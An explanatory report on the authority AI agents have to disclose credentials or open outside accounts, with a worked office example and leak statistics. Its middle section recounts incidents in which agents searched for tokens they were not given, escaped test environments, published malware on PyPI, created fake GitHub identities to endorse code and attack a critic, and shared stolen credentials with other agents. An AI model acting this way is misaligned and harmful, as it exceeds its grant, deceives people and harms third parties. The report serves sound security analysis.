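# Credential disclosure and account creation by AI agents: why they need separate authority

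## What authority does an AI agent have when it is given a task?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and running actions in other software. It can book a holiday, correct a personnel record or repair a program that no longer builds. To do this, it needs access to the systems involved, usually through a credential, which is a password, key or other information that lets its holder act as someone or use a service.

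While carrying out a task, an agent may disclose credentials or create external accounts, and the effects of either can outlast the task. Credential disclosure means making a credential available to a recipient who has no existing right to hold it. External account creation means causing an outside service to register a new account in the organisation's name, or one whose obligations fall on the organisation. An agent may do either simply because it is the quickest way to finish, but this can leave someone else with a working key, or the organisation owing a monthly fee to a firm it had never dealt with. The person who set the task may not have agreed to that, or may have had no right to agree to it. Whether the agent had authority for such a step depends on what authority it receives when it is given a task.

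### From a goal to a series of actions

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. The tools are operations that other software offers, such as searching a mailbox, reading a customer record or submitting a web form. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses among these tools, is typically the language model itself running in a loop. It breaks the objective into smaller steps, picks a tool and fills in the details (which file, which recipient, how much money). Other software runs the tool and returns a result, which the planner reads before it picks again.

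Suppose a manager asks a company's operations agent on Monday to have a customer survey running by Friday. The manager has specified an outcome and a deadline, but left the agent to work out which software will host the survey, where the customer list will come from, who gets to see it and who pays. The agent's plan may change as it works, for example if it finds last year's questionnaire or a half-finished contract with a survey firm in the company's files. By Wednesday it could be doing things that nobody would have guessed from the instruction.

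Programmers fix the possible sequences of calls in ordinary software in advance, and a reviewer can read them before anything runs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026), a survey of research on limiting what agents may do, starts from this difference between ordinary software and agents. In its example, an assistant must prepare a report from approved records and deliver it to one recipient. The assistant can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to a hosted analysis service. The recipient gets a report either way, but the second option also gives the hosted service the records, and the person who asked for the report never chose between the two.

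### Credentials, and what they prove

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "credential" narrowly in its *Glossary* for digital identity, as a record that ties an identity to the things a person logs in with. The everyday sense is wider.

| Credential | What it is |
|---|---|
| Password | A secret that a person chooses, or a service assigns, for logging in |
| Session cookie | A string that a website gives the browser after login, so that the user need not log in again on every page |
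| API key | A string that a program sends with its requests to another program, commonly to identify the software making the request |
| Access token | A string that lets an application use certain services on a person's behalf |
| Private key | The secret half of a pair of cryptographic keys, with which its holder can sign or decrypt messages |
| One-time code | A code that works for a single login, often from a phone app or a text message |
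| Recovery code | A code for regaining an account when the usual way of logging in no longer works |

An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands two programs use to communicate. Agents do much of their work through APIs, so keys and tokens are at least as important to that work as passwords.

These credentials last for different lengths of time. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a login code that a service sends to somebody's phone must expire within ten minutes and work only once. Passwords have no such time limit. The same rules forbid services to demand routine password changes, and require a change only when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. When an agent uses an access token, the person is often absent. NIST's *Session Management* warns that a token may remain valid long after the person has left the application,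 and that a service should not take the token alone as a sign that the person is there.

Many credentials, such as plain session cookies, are bearer credentials, meaning they work for anyone who holds them, without further proof of identity. A private key can be used more safely, because its holder can prove possession by signing a message without sending the key.

A service that receives a credential must first authenticate the caller, which South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, define as confirming who somebody is. It can then determine what that identity may do, which is authorisation. Authentication comes first because a service cannot look up the rights of a caller it has not identified. Chandramouli and Butcher (2025), in *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, add that every API request carries at least two identities,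 the calling software and the user behind it, and that the service should check both.

Suppose the operations agent logs in to the company's survey software with the administrator's password. The software authenticates the agent as the administrator, looks up what administrators may do, and lets the agent do it. Both checks work as designed, but they don't test whether the manager's message on Monday covered logging in as the administrator.

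The 2026 paper *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* treats credential checks as necessary but insufficient, because they don't establish whether the user's current request justifies a particular tool call. If a user requests a summary of some records and the agent then exports them because of something it read in an outside document, the credential may permit both actions. A model's choice of a tool is therefore poor evidence that anyone authorised its use.

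### Authority, permission, grant and approval

Zhou and Zhang give each of these four words a separate meaning, though people use them almost interchangeably in conversation. The distinctions matter a good deal for passwords and new accounts.

*Authority* is all the resources a principal may use and all the effects it may produce. A principal is anyone or anything that can hold authority, such as a manager, a company, an agent or an outside service. A *permission* is a single rule that allows one operation or kind of access, such as reading a given folder. A *grant* is the part of a user's authority that passes to an agent for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policies. An *approval* is an explicit yes from the user or a designated reviewer that either allows one sensitive operation or widens the grant.

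By definition, the manager cannot grant authority that the manager does not have. If company policy reserves the administrator password for the IT department, no wording of Monday's message would give the agent the right to use it. Similarly, an approval counts only if it comes from someone with the authority to give it, so a supplier who would find the key convenient cannot provide one.

Zhou and Zhang also insist that an agent's list of tools describes what it can call, not what it is authorised to do. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's *effective authority* at a given moment as the set of all operations, each paired with a resource, that it can bring about, either directly or through a credential within its reach. Despite its name, the term describes what the agent is able to do, whether or not a grant entitles it to do so.

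An agent can have far more access than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. If the user connects it with an older, broad type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. If the user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two of those tools, both read-only. It could also call the others, but the user has given no sign of wanting it to.

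The user did decide something by connecting such a powerful token, just as a company that gives its agent a payment card presumably expects it to buy something at some point. But the user picks a token once, from the permission levels available, with many future tasks in mind. The next task might be to fix a failing build, which does require changing code. A broad token is therefore good evidence that the user wanted to avoid reconnecting the assistant every morning, but rather weak evidence about any one task. A grant may also cover one route to a goal but not another, just as permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anybody.

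### Least privilege and prompt injection

The usual remedy for excess access is the principle of least privilege, which is to give a person or program only the access the job requires. Security engineers have recommended it since the 1970s but have mostly failed to achieve it, even in systems without agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of the permissions they held. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

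Limiting an agent to the authority its task requires is harder because much of an agent's value lies in handling tasks nobody foresaw, so developers tend to give it a wide set of tools and credentials at the outset. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani et al., 2026) argues that limits have to apply at several levels at once. They should govern which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it has picked, and the details of the call, including the recipient and the amount. They should also restrict how much data comes back to the model and how much authority a helper agent receives. For example, an agent preparing a survey may need to send email without needing to send a particular attachment to a particular recipient.

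An agent with suitable access can still make bad choices about how to use it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks to measure how often this happens. Each task came with six tools that could each complete it alone, three of them modest and three needlessly powerful. In one task, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. The modest tools made the change through the normal personnel software, with its checks and notifications. The powerful ones wrote directly to the employee database, forced the change through an IT console, or used master credentials to alter every company directory at once. Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones in more than 30% of tasks. The best three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, did so in less than 10%.

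Models turned to powerful tools more often when the researchers made the modest ones return temporary errors, such as "service unavailable". GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after one modest tool had failed and in 35 after two had. These were simulations, and the strongest models now have successors, so the exact rates will have changed. The pattern is still a concern for agents that are working to a deadline when a login page fails to load.

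Telling the agent which tools are powerful helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and labelled each tool with its level of privilege. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by as much as 19.3 percentage points, or half. On most models, however, they mainly delayed use of the powerful tool until each of the less powerful ones had failed once. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked best, raising the share of tasks that a model finished without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. In nearly half the tasks, the model still used a powerful tool or failed to finish.

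So far the agent has only been overeager, but an adversary can also misdirect it through prompt injection. This means planting text in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it follow someone else's instructions. In a case that Parkinson and colleagues recount, an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found, all of which the user's token allowed.

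We can explain what is wrong here in terms of grants, without guessing at the agent's motives. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent with a grant to send a summary to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, which settles a detail that the grant left open. A document the agent has retrieved contains a request to copy in Bob as well. That request would enlarge the grant, which a document has no authority to do, however relevant the rest of it may be.

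A prompt is a weak safeguard, however firmly worded. South and colleagues consider a user who gives an agent credit card details and tells it to keep to a budget. The limit then depends entirely on the model behaving reliably and resisting attack, so they would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit. Governments have begun to give similar advice. In May 2026, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance on agents with five partner agencies from the United States and four allied countries (CISA, 2026). According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agencies advise organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to start them on low-risk work.

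### The survey that is due on Friday

By Tuesday afternoon the operations agent has found three ways to meet its deadline.

The company already pays for a survey tool, but nobody has given the agent an account on it. The administrator's password is in a vault (a program for storing secrets) that the agent can open. The agent could fetch the password, log in and send the survey within the hour.

The agent could also ask for help. The survey feature from the company's customer database vendor isn't working, and the vendor's support desk has offered to fix it overnight if someone sends the company's API key. The agent has the key and can send email.

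The agent could instead sign up for a new survey service. The sign-up page requires a company email address, a payment card and acceptance of the terms. The agent can use an address and a card it has access to, and it can tick the box to accept the terms.

No software blocks any of these three actions, and each would get a survey to customers by Friday. The manager mentioned none of them on Monday and may not know that the vault or the support desk exists. Depending on the company, an employee with the same instruction might readily log in to the existing tool but hesitate to email the key, or do the reverse. Which of the three, if any, did the manager's instruction authorise?

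## What have AI agents done with credentials and accounts that nobody authorised?

AI companies and a government institute have reported incidents that resemble each of the operations agent's three options. Agents have searched for credentials nobody gave them, passed keys to others and opened accounts with outside services. The milder cases come from employees' everyday work with coding agents, and the serious ones come mostly from security tests. In these tests, a tester asks the model to break into a supposedly fictional computer system and switches off the filters that would normally stop the model.

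### Everyday work

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several entries from Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour inside the company. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anyone who could read the upload could then have used GitHub as that engineer, within the token's permissions. Whether this was credential disclosure depends on who else had access to the cluster, which Anthropic doesn't mention. The token stayed inside the company, which limits the damage, but colleagues don't normally have a right to each other's tokens.

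In another entry, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching for other API tokens without asking the user what to do. Any of those tokens might have been meant for a different job. The agent was looking for authority that the user had not granted, although the search itself disclosed nothing. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, models similarly turned to powerful tools more often after less powerful ones had failed.

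A third agent tried to share a script through an outside GitHub service to get it debugged. Anthropic treats this as a leak because the user may consider the script confidential. Programmers sometimes leave keys in scripts, so an agent could disclose a credential this way without intending to.

Anthropic attributes the entries in its log to overeagerness, meaning the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. Its first example is an agent using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic says overeagerness is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

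Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts a further group of cases into four categories. In one, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the report's cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and it withholds the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The form submission is probably the closest of these to an unrequested sign-up, since in both an agent sends an outside organisation something that a person should have decided whether to send.

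Opening an account is not one of the four categories, and none of the log entries in Anthropic's article on auto mode involves one. This is only weak evidence that agents don't open unrequested accounts in everyday work, because the log contains only what somebody noticed. An engineer may well notice a deleted file the same day, whereas a free trial can go unnoticed until the first invoice.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the Python package

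A security test provides a much fuller example of an agent opening accounts. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents this review found, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations.

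All three began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester invents a scenario, hides secret information (the "flag") on a machine and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercises.

In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach the flag by publishing a package of malicious code on PyPI, the public registry from which people install most Python software. It needed an account to publish there, which required an email address, which in turn seemed to require a phone number. The model couldn't find a free phone number, so it tried to get money by using credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency, without success. It then went back to looking for an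 email address, found a free email service, registered the PyPI account and published the package.

Each of these tasks followed from the one before, but the original instruction mentioned only the flag. A person reviewing the plan at the start would have had little reason to expect the model to get an email address or raise funds, because it discovered what it needed as it went along.

The package was on PyPI for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package collected some of the company's credentials and sent them to Claude, which used them to access a company database. When Claude uploaded the package, it did not know the company existed. Before it had the PyPI account, Claude could write malicious code but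 had no way to distribute it to strangers.

In its July account, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told they had no internet access. Some of Mythos 5's written reasoning supported this. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and because it took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged them.

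In September, Anthropic revised this explanation in a longer assessment. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when the only evidence was what Claude said about them.

Much of the new evidence came from resampling experiments, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the record, change the information it sees and check whether it acts differently. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. If a false belief that the internet wasn't real had been driving the model, these signs should have stopped it. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

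The researchers also took the responses Mythos 5 had received from other systems during the run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the work that led up to them. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the responses came from a real system. So Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, but did so less well in the middle of a task it could finish only by ignoring that evidence. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It calls the other problem recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

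The same experiments gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the company as real but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Clearly stating what the agent was authorised to do might therefore have prevented at least some of its attacks. The result for Mythos 5 is less encouraging, but in that experiment the researchers added evidence that the environment was real rather than evidence about permission.

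Anthropic then built simulated tests based on the incidents, including a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions roughly 30% of the time. In every case, the newer models had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

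### The AI Security Institute's tests

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had an incident involving agents it had deliberately given internet access, mainly so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see what the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs across seven models, in which agents were asked to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI found that agents in 10 of these runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

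| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It had apparently mistaken the project for part of the challenge. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent opened a GitHub account and submitted the code, then opened a second account, posed as another person and endorsed the code.

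A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the project's maintainer that the code contained malware. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent then used its second account to try to discredit him. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The second account was useful to the agent because people on GitHub would naturally assume that two accounts belonged to two people. Opening accounts let the agent invent supporters rather than act as an existing person, as it could have with a stolen password.

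One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing accounts the agent had created, and later agents found and used them. The instructions presumably disclosed credentials publicly, since an agent needs some way to log in to an existing account. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' activity had broken its terms of service.

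AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt gave the agent reason to think it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it had not thought models with safety training would need such instructions.

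Both developers stressed that the test conditions were unusual. Anthropic said the prompts set no specific restrictions on internet use, and OpenAI said the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use" (eSecurity Planet, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, 2026). Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

These replies explain why nothing stopped the agents, but they don't show that the agents had permission. AISI had provided internet access for downloading tools. A human tester with the same access would be unlikely to think they were allowed to invent a colleague just because no rule forbade it.

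On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the actions in Mythos 5's nine runs as affecting real people and organisations, which is compatible with AISI's finding of no harm. The maintainer and the student, for example, had to deal with the agent even though its attack failed. AISI (2026) presents its investigation as a study of how alignment failures (the model not acting as intended or not respecting its limits) contributed to the incident, alongside the security weaknesses AISI had already begun to fix.

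AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

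Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one. On this view, the 30% figure for Anthropic's newer models still matters, even though they had stated that the test was simulated. Mythos 5 also stated that it was in a simulation while uploading malware to the real PyPI.

Newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which language models simulated the whole scenario, so no action reached a real person. GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions, including creating fake identities, more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's models improved on Anthropic's own tests. The tests differ, so the results can't be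 used to rank the two companies, but they are evidence against assuming that the problem will fade with each release.

### Exposed credentials in the OpenAI incident

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review largely involved credentials that other people had already leaked. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet in July 2026. Some ran on an unreleased research model and others on GPT-5.6 Sol. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might host solutions to their exercises. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them, together with flaws in the platform's software, to enter its internal systems. They then downloaded four private code repositories.

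Using an exposed credential is different from disclosing one. The owners of these credentials had lost control of them before any agent used them, and an agent that only logs in with one does not give it to anyone else. But the agent does act under the identity of a person who never agreed to this. A rule against sending keys to outsiders would not forbid that, or forbid the operations agent from taking the administrator's password out of the vault for its own use.

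The same agents also shared credentials. Agents in separate runs had been leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI server meant for distributing software. On July 10, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset, confirmed that the accounts could make changes on the platform, and posted the credentials to that server, where agents in later runs could use them.

It is debatable whether anyone can disclose a credential that is already public. The other agents could in principle have found the same dataset, but they now had a list of credentials already checked. Disclosure is clearer in the case of a credential that the agents extracted from Hugging Face's production systems. They also posted it on the message board, and an agent in a separate run used it. OpenAI and Hugging Face therefore had to deal with recipients in other test runs as well as the agent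 that first obtained the credential.

Earlier, in late June, an agent used administrator access that another agent had gained to create a lasting user account for itself on the software server. OpenAI discovered the account on July 5, while investigating why the server had stopped working. This does not meet the definition of external account creation, because the server was OpenAI's own. The account would still have let agents back in after the original run finished, until OpenAI took the server offline.

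OpenAI's report also describes a case that began with a much more ordinary task. During a training run in May, an agent needed a file from a protein database. When a public search failed to find it, the agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for it there. Nobody had asked this agent to attack anything. It was missing a file and could reach somebody else's credential, a position similar to that of the operations agent with its survey.

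### How often this happens in normal work

The protein case suggests that agents may misuse credentials outside security work, but one case can't show how often this happens. The larger incidents are little help in estimating that, because they come from exercises that asked the agent to break into something, and an agent told to sort invoices has less reason to look for a way into anybody's systems.

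Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use. In its tests, the filters shipped with Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents. But these filters are designed to detect cyberattacks. Signing up for a survey service is not an attack, so a filter of this kind would be unlikely to stop the operations agent from doing it.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of all runs and 21% of Mythos 5's runs. These figures are not a general rate, because the runs all involved the same sort of difficult challenge and some had a faulty prompt. AISI wrote that it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts.

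Anthropic ran a far wider search after finding a fourth incident that its first review had missed. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from testing and training for signs of internet access, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Incidents as serious as the PyPI case therefore seem to be very rare in Anthropic's testing and training. But in many of those transcripts the model presumably had no internet access, so it could not have opened an outside account. A search for severe incidents also would not show how often an agent uploads a token to the wrong cluster. Investigators cannot rely on victims to report what a search misses, either. When Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the first three incidents, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

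Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions by agents in everyday work to test an automated system for approving what agents do. An employee had refused each action at the time, or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Some of the 52 did not involve credentials, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions they came from. It also has a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, but it gathered the two sets separately, so dividing 52 by 10,000 would not give the rate of overeager actions.

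Anthropic tested the same system on a third set of 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data out of a company, some of which contain credentials. Anthropic generated these attempts to measure how well the system recognises a leak, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent would attempt one unprompted. Yang and colleagues simulated office tasks that are closer to normal work, but they measured how often models chose needlessly powerful tools, some of which used master credentials. A model can choose such a tool without giving a credential to anyone.

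According to the reports on the PyPI, AISI and OpenAI incidents, the behaviour came from agents pursuing the tasks their testers had set, with no outside attacker steering them. How often prompt injection leads an agent to reveal a secret would need to be measured separately, because it depends partly on how often attackers plant text and where the agent reads.

To estimate how often agents hand over keys or open accounts without permission in normal work, a company would have to count the tasks in which either action would have helped the agent finish, then check how often the agent took it without permission. The company would need to look for the accounts and messages directly, because a log of complaints would omit sign-ups that caused no problems.

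## What changes when a credential is disclosed?

If the operations agent emails the company's API key to the database vendor's support desk, a technician there gains access to the company's account until somebody cancels the key. This happens even though sending the email changes no customer records and moves no money.

### Using, reading and disclosing

An agent can use, read or disclose a credential, and each can happen without the others. It *uses* a credential when it gets a service to carry out an operation that the credential permits. It *reads* one when the credential's text enters the model's context, which is the material the model is working from. It *discloses* one when it makes the credential available to a recipient who has no existing right to hold it. A browser that fills in a saved password lets an agent use the password without reading it. An agent that opens a settings file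 to check a date may read a key it never uses. An agent that emails such a file to a stranger without opening it discloses the key without reading or using it.

Permission systems often fail to separate using a credential from disclosing it. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) use the term "authorization by exposure" for the usual arrangement, in which developers let an agent use a secret by putting it where the agent can read it. An agent that can read a key can also copy it into anything it writes, so permission to use the key brings the ability to disclose it. Yu and colleagues object in particular to giving agents *reusable authority*, the ability to cause more than one operation at a service. For example, an agent that needs to send one email could ask another program to send it, instead of reading the mailbox password and gaining the ability to send any number of emails.

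They compared ten existing designs for handling agents' secrets or permissions. Some kept the secret from the agent, and others recorded who had delegated what to whom, but none fully combined hiding the secret with tying each approval to one operation. They had some interest in finding this gap because they were proposing an alternative, a custodian that holds the secret and carries out approved operations.

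Zhou and Zhang's distinction between reading a document and sending it also applies to keys. Permission to take the API key out of the vault allows the operations agent to have the key, but doesn't determine whether the support desk may have it.

### Why disclosure amounts to delegation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call it *propagation* when a principal with access to something authorises another principal to access it too. An administrator normally does this by adding a name to an access list. Emailing a bearer credential has much the same practical effect without changing the list.

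Suppose the technician receives the key and puts it into a program. The key is a bearer credential, so the database carries out the program's requests after checking that the key is valid. If the key can be used to export and delete customer records, the technician can do both, even though the fault concerned only the survey feature. The agent can't send the key with only the access needed to repair surveys.

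If a company discloses its database key to a technician, an auditor checking who has access will still see only one key, issued to the company, and no record of the technician. A bearer credential works like a theatre ticket, admitting whoever holds it without checking their name. Saltzer and Schroeder call such systems ticket-oriented.

On Thursday, somebody deletes 4,000 customer records, and the log records the deletion under the company's key. The company has to work out whether its agent, its other software or the technician did it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else. In delegation, the representative keeps its own identity, and the token can name both parties. In impersonation, the representative is "indistinguishable" from the original party within the rights the token carries. The technician has received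 a delegate's powers, but the log records the technician's actions as the company's.

The log may have been unclear even before the technician arrived. South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. If the agent had been using the manager's own login, the log would show the manager, the agent and the technician under one name.

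Delegation is a deliberate act, so an agent that leaks a key by accident has not delegated authority in the strict sense. The company never gave the technician a grant, and the agent may have had no authority to pass one on. But the database can't distinguish a technician with a grant from one without, so the leak has the same practical result as delegation.

These problems are older than AI agents. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes people giving their passwords to outside applications, for example so that a printing service can fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner then can't limit the printing service to certain photos or to one week, and a break-in there exposes everything the password protects. OAuth, a standard for granting access to applications, replaces the shared password with a separate token that can have its own limits. An agent that emails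 a password or a broad key brings back the problems of password sharing.

### How agents disclose credentials

Sending a key to a support desk is a visible step, but an agent can also disclose a credential as a side effect of other work, sometimes to recipients it has no reason to think about.

Credentials can leak through a log, the record a program keeps of its activity. Programmers print values to logs when debugging, and anyone who can read the log can then read any key among them. An agent's model may also see the key, because the software that runs an agent commonly feeds a program's printed output back to the model. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and found credential leaks in 520. Printing and debug logging accounted for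 73.5% of the issues they classed as vulnerabilities rather than malicious.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found such leaks to be much rarer in a different collection. An automated search flagged 2,511 skills, about 5% of the collection, as possibly printing a credential. The researchers checked all 433 with the clearest signs and found that only 22 printed a real secret. In a sample from another 652 flagged skills, about 11% leaked a secret, which suggests a total of around a hundred leaking skills among nearly 49,000. Chen and colleagues ran the skills as well as reading their code, which may explain some of the difference, because some secrets appear only when a program is running.

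When a program prints a key into the model's context, the agent has read it. If the model runs on an outside provider's computers, the provider also receives the key as part of the prompt. Zhou and Zhang hold that using a hosted service requires permission to disclose the inputs to that service. A company's contract with its model provider may give that permission in general terms, so it is debatable whether every such prompt is a disclosure. But it would be odd to read that contract as the database vendor's consent for the model provider to hold the vendor's keys.

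An agent can also save a key in a code commit, a recorded change to a project's files. If the project is public, anyone can read the key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits that listed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author leaked secrets about twice as often as commits in general over the year, but by December the rate had fallen to roughly the human level. A person ultimately made each of those commits, so the agent was not solely responsible. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the problem appears.

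Credentials also leak through support chats and tickets. In GitGuardian's data on leaks inside organisations, 28% of incidents arose entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of these as critical, compared with 43.7% of incidents found only in code. People often paste keys into such tools during urgent troubleshooting. The operations agent is in the same situation, except that its support desk belongs to another company.

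A web form can ask for a key too. The new survey service might offer to import the customer list if the agent pastes in the database key. Some forms put what they receive into the page's address, and Jones and Hardt (2012) warn in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* that tokens in addresses can end up in browser histories and server logs. A private link that opens without a login is itself a bearer credential. *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of sensitive links in public collections, revisited 2,000 links it had flagged as leaks and found that 38% still opened without a login after 75 days.

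An agent may pass a key to another agent along with part of the task. This is not disclosure if the second agent already has a right to the key. But South notes that when agents delegate tasks to other agents, there is no clear mechanism for narrowing the authority at each step. The last agent in the chain may therefore hold the same broad key as the first, while the person who set the task may know about only the first agent.

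### What revocation can and cannot undo

When a company revokes a credential, the issuing service stops accepting every copy of it, including copies the company doesn't know about. But revocation can't make the technician forget what was in the database, recover an exported customer list or recall an email sent under the company's name. If the credential was a password that somebody also used for other accounts, it may still open them.

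Revoking a credential also cuts off everyone who was using it properly. Hardt points out that an owner who has shared a password can't revoke one recipient's access without revoking everyone's. GitGuardian gives this as one reason companies leave leaked keys active. They have copied the keys into build systems and shared them with vendors, and replacing a key could disrupt all of them at once.

Deleting the exposed copy of a credential is easier than revoking the credential, but achieves less. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the landing pages of about ten million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. They emailed the organisations responsible, then checked the sites and credentials every day for two weeks. Exposures fell by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but working credentials fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After nearly six months,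 660 credentials still worked, and exposures had risen again to 1,019, probably because developers had accidentally republished some of the credentials.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes a similar problem with a sensitive list of software package names invented by language models. The research team published the list by mistake on April 30 and did not notice until July 23. People downloaded an archived version 20 times, and on July 26 somebody made a public copy of the whole project. The team removed the list from the current version in August and from the project's history in November, but the outside copy still contains it. The team now treats the list as public because no issuing service can cancel it, as one could cancel a key. Chen and colleagues found that some credentials also survived in independent copies after developers had removed them from the original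 projects.

### A simple model of exposure

A rough measure of how much a disclosure exposes has three factors:

**Exposure = what the credential permits × who can obtain it × how long it works**

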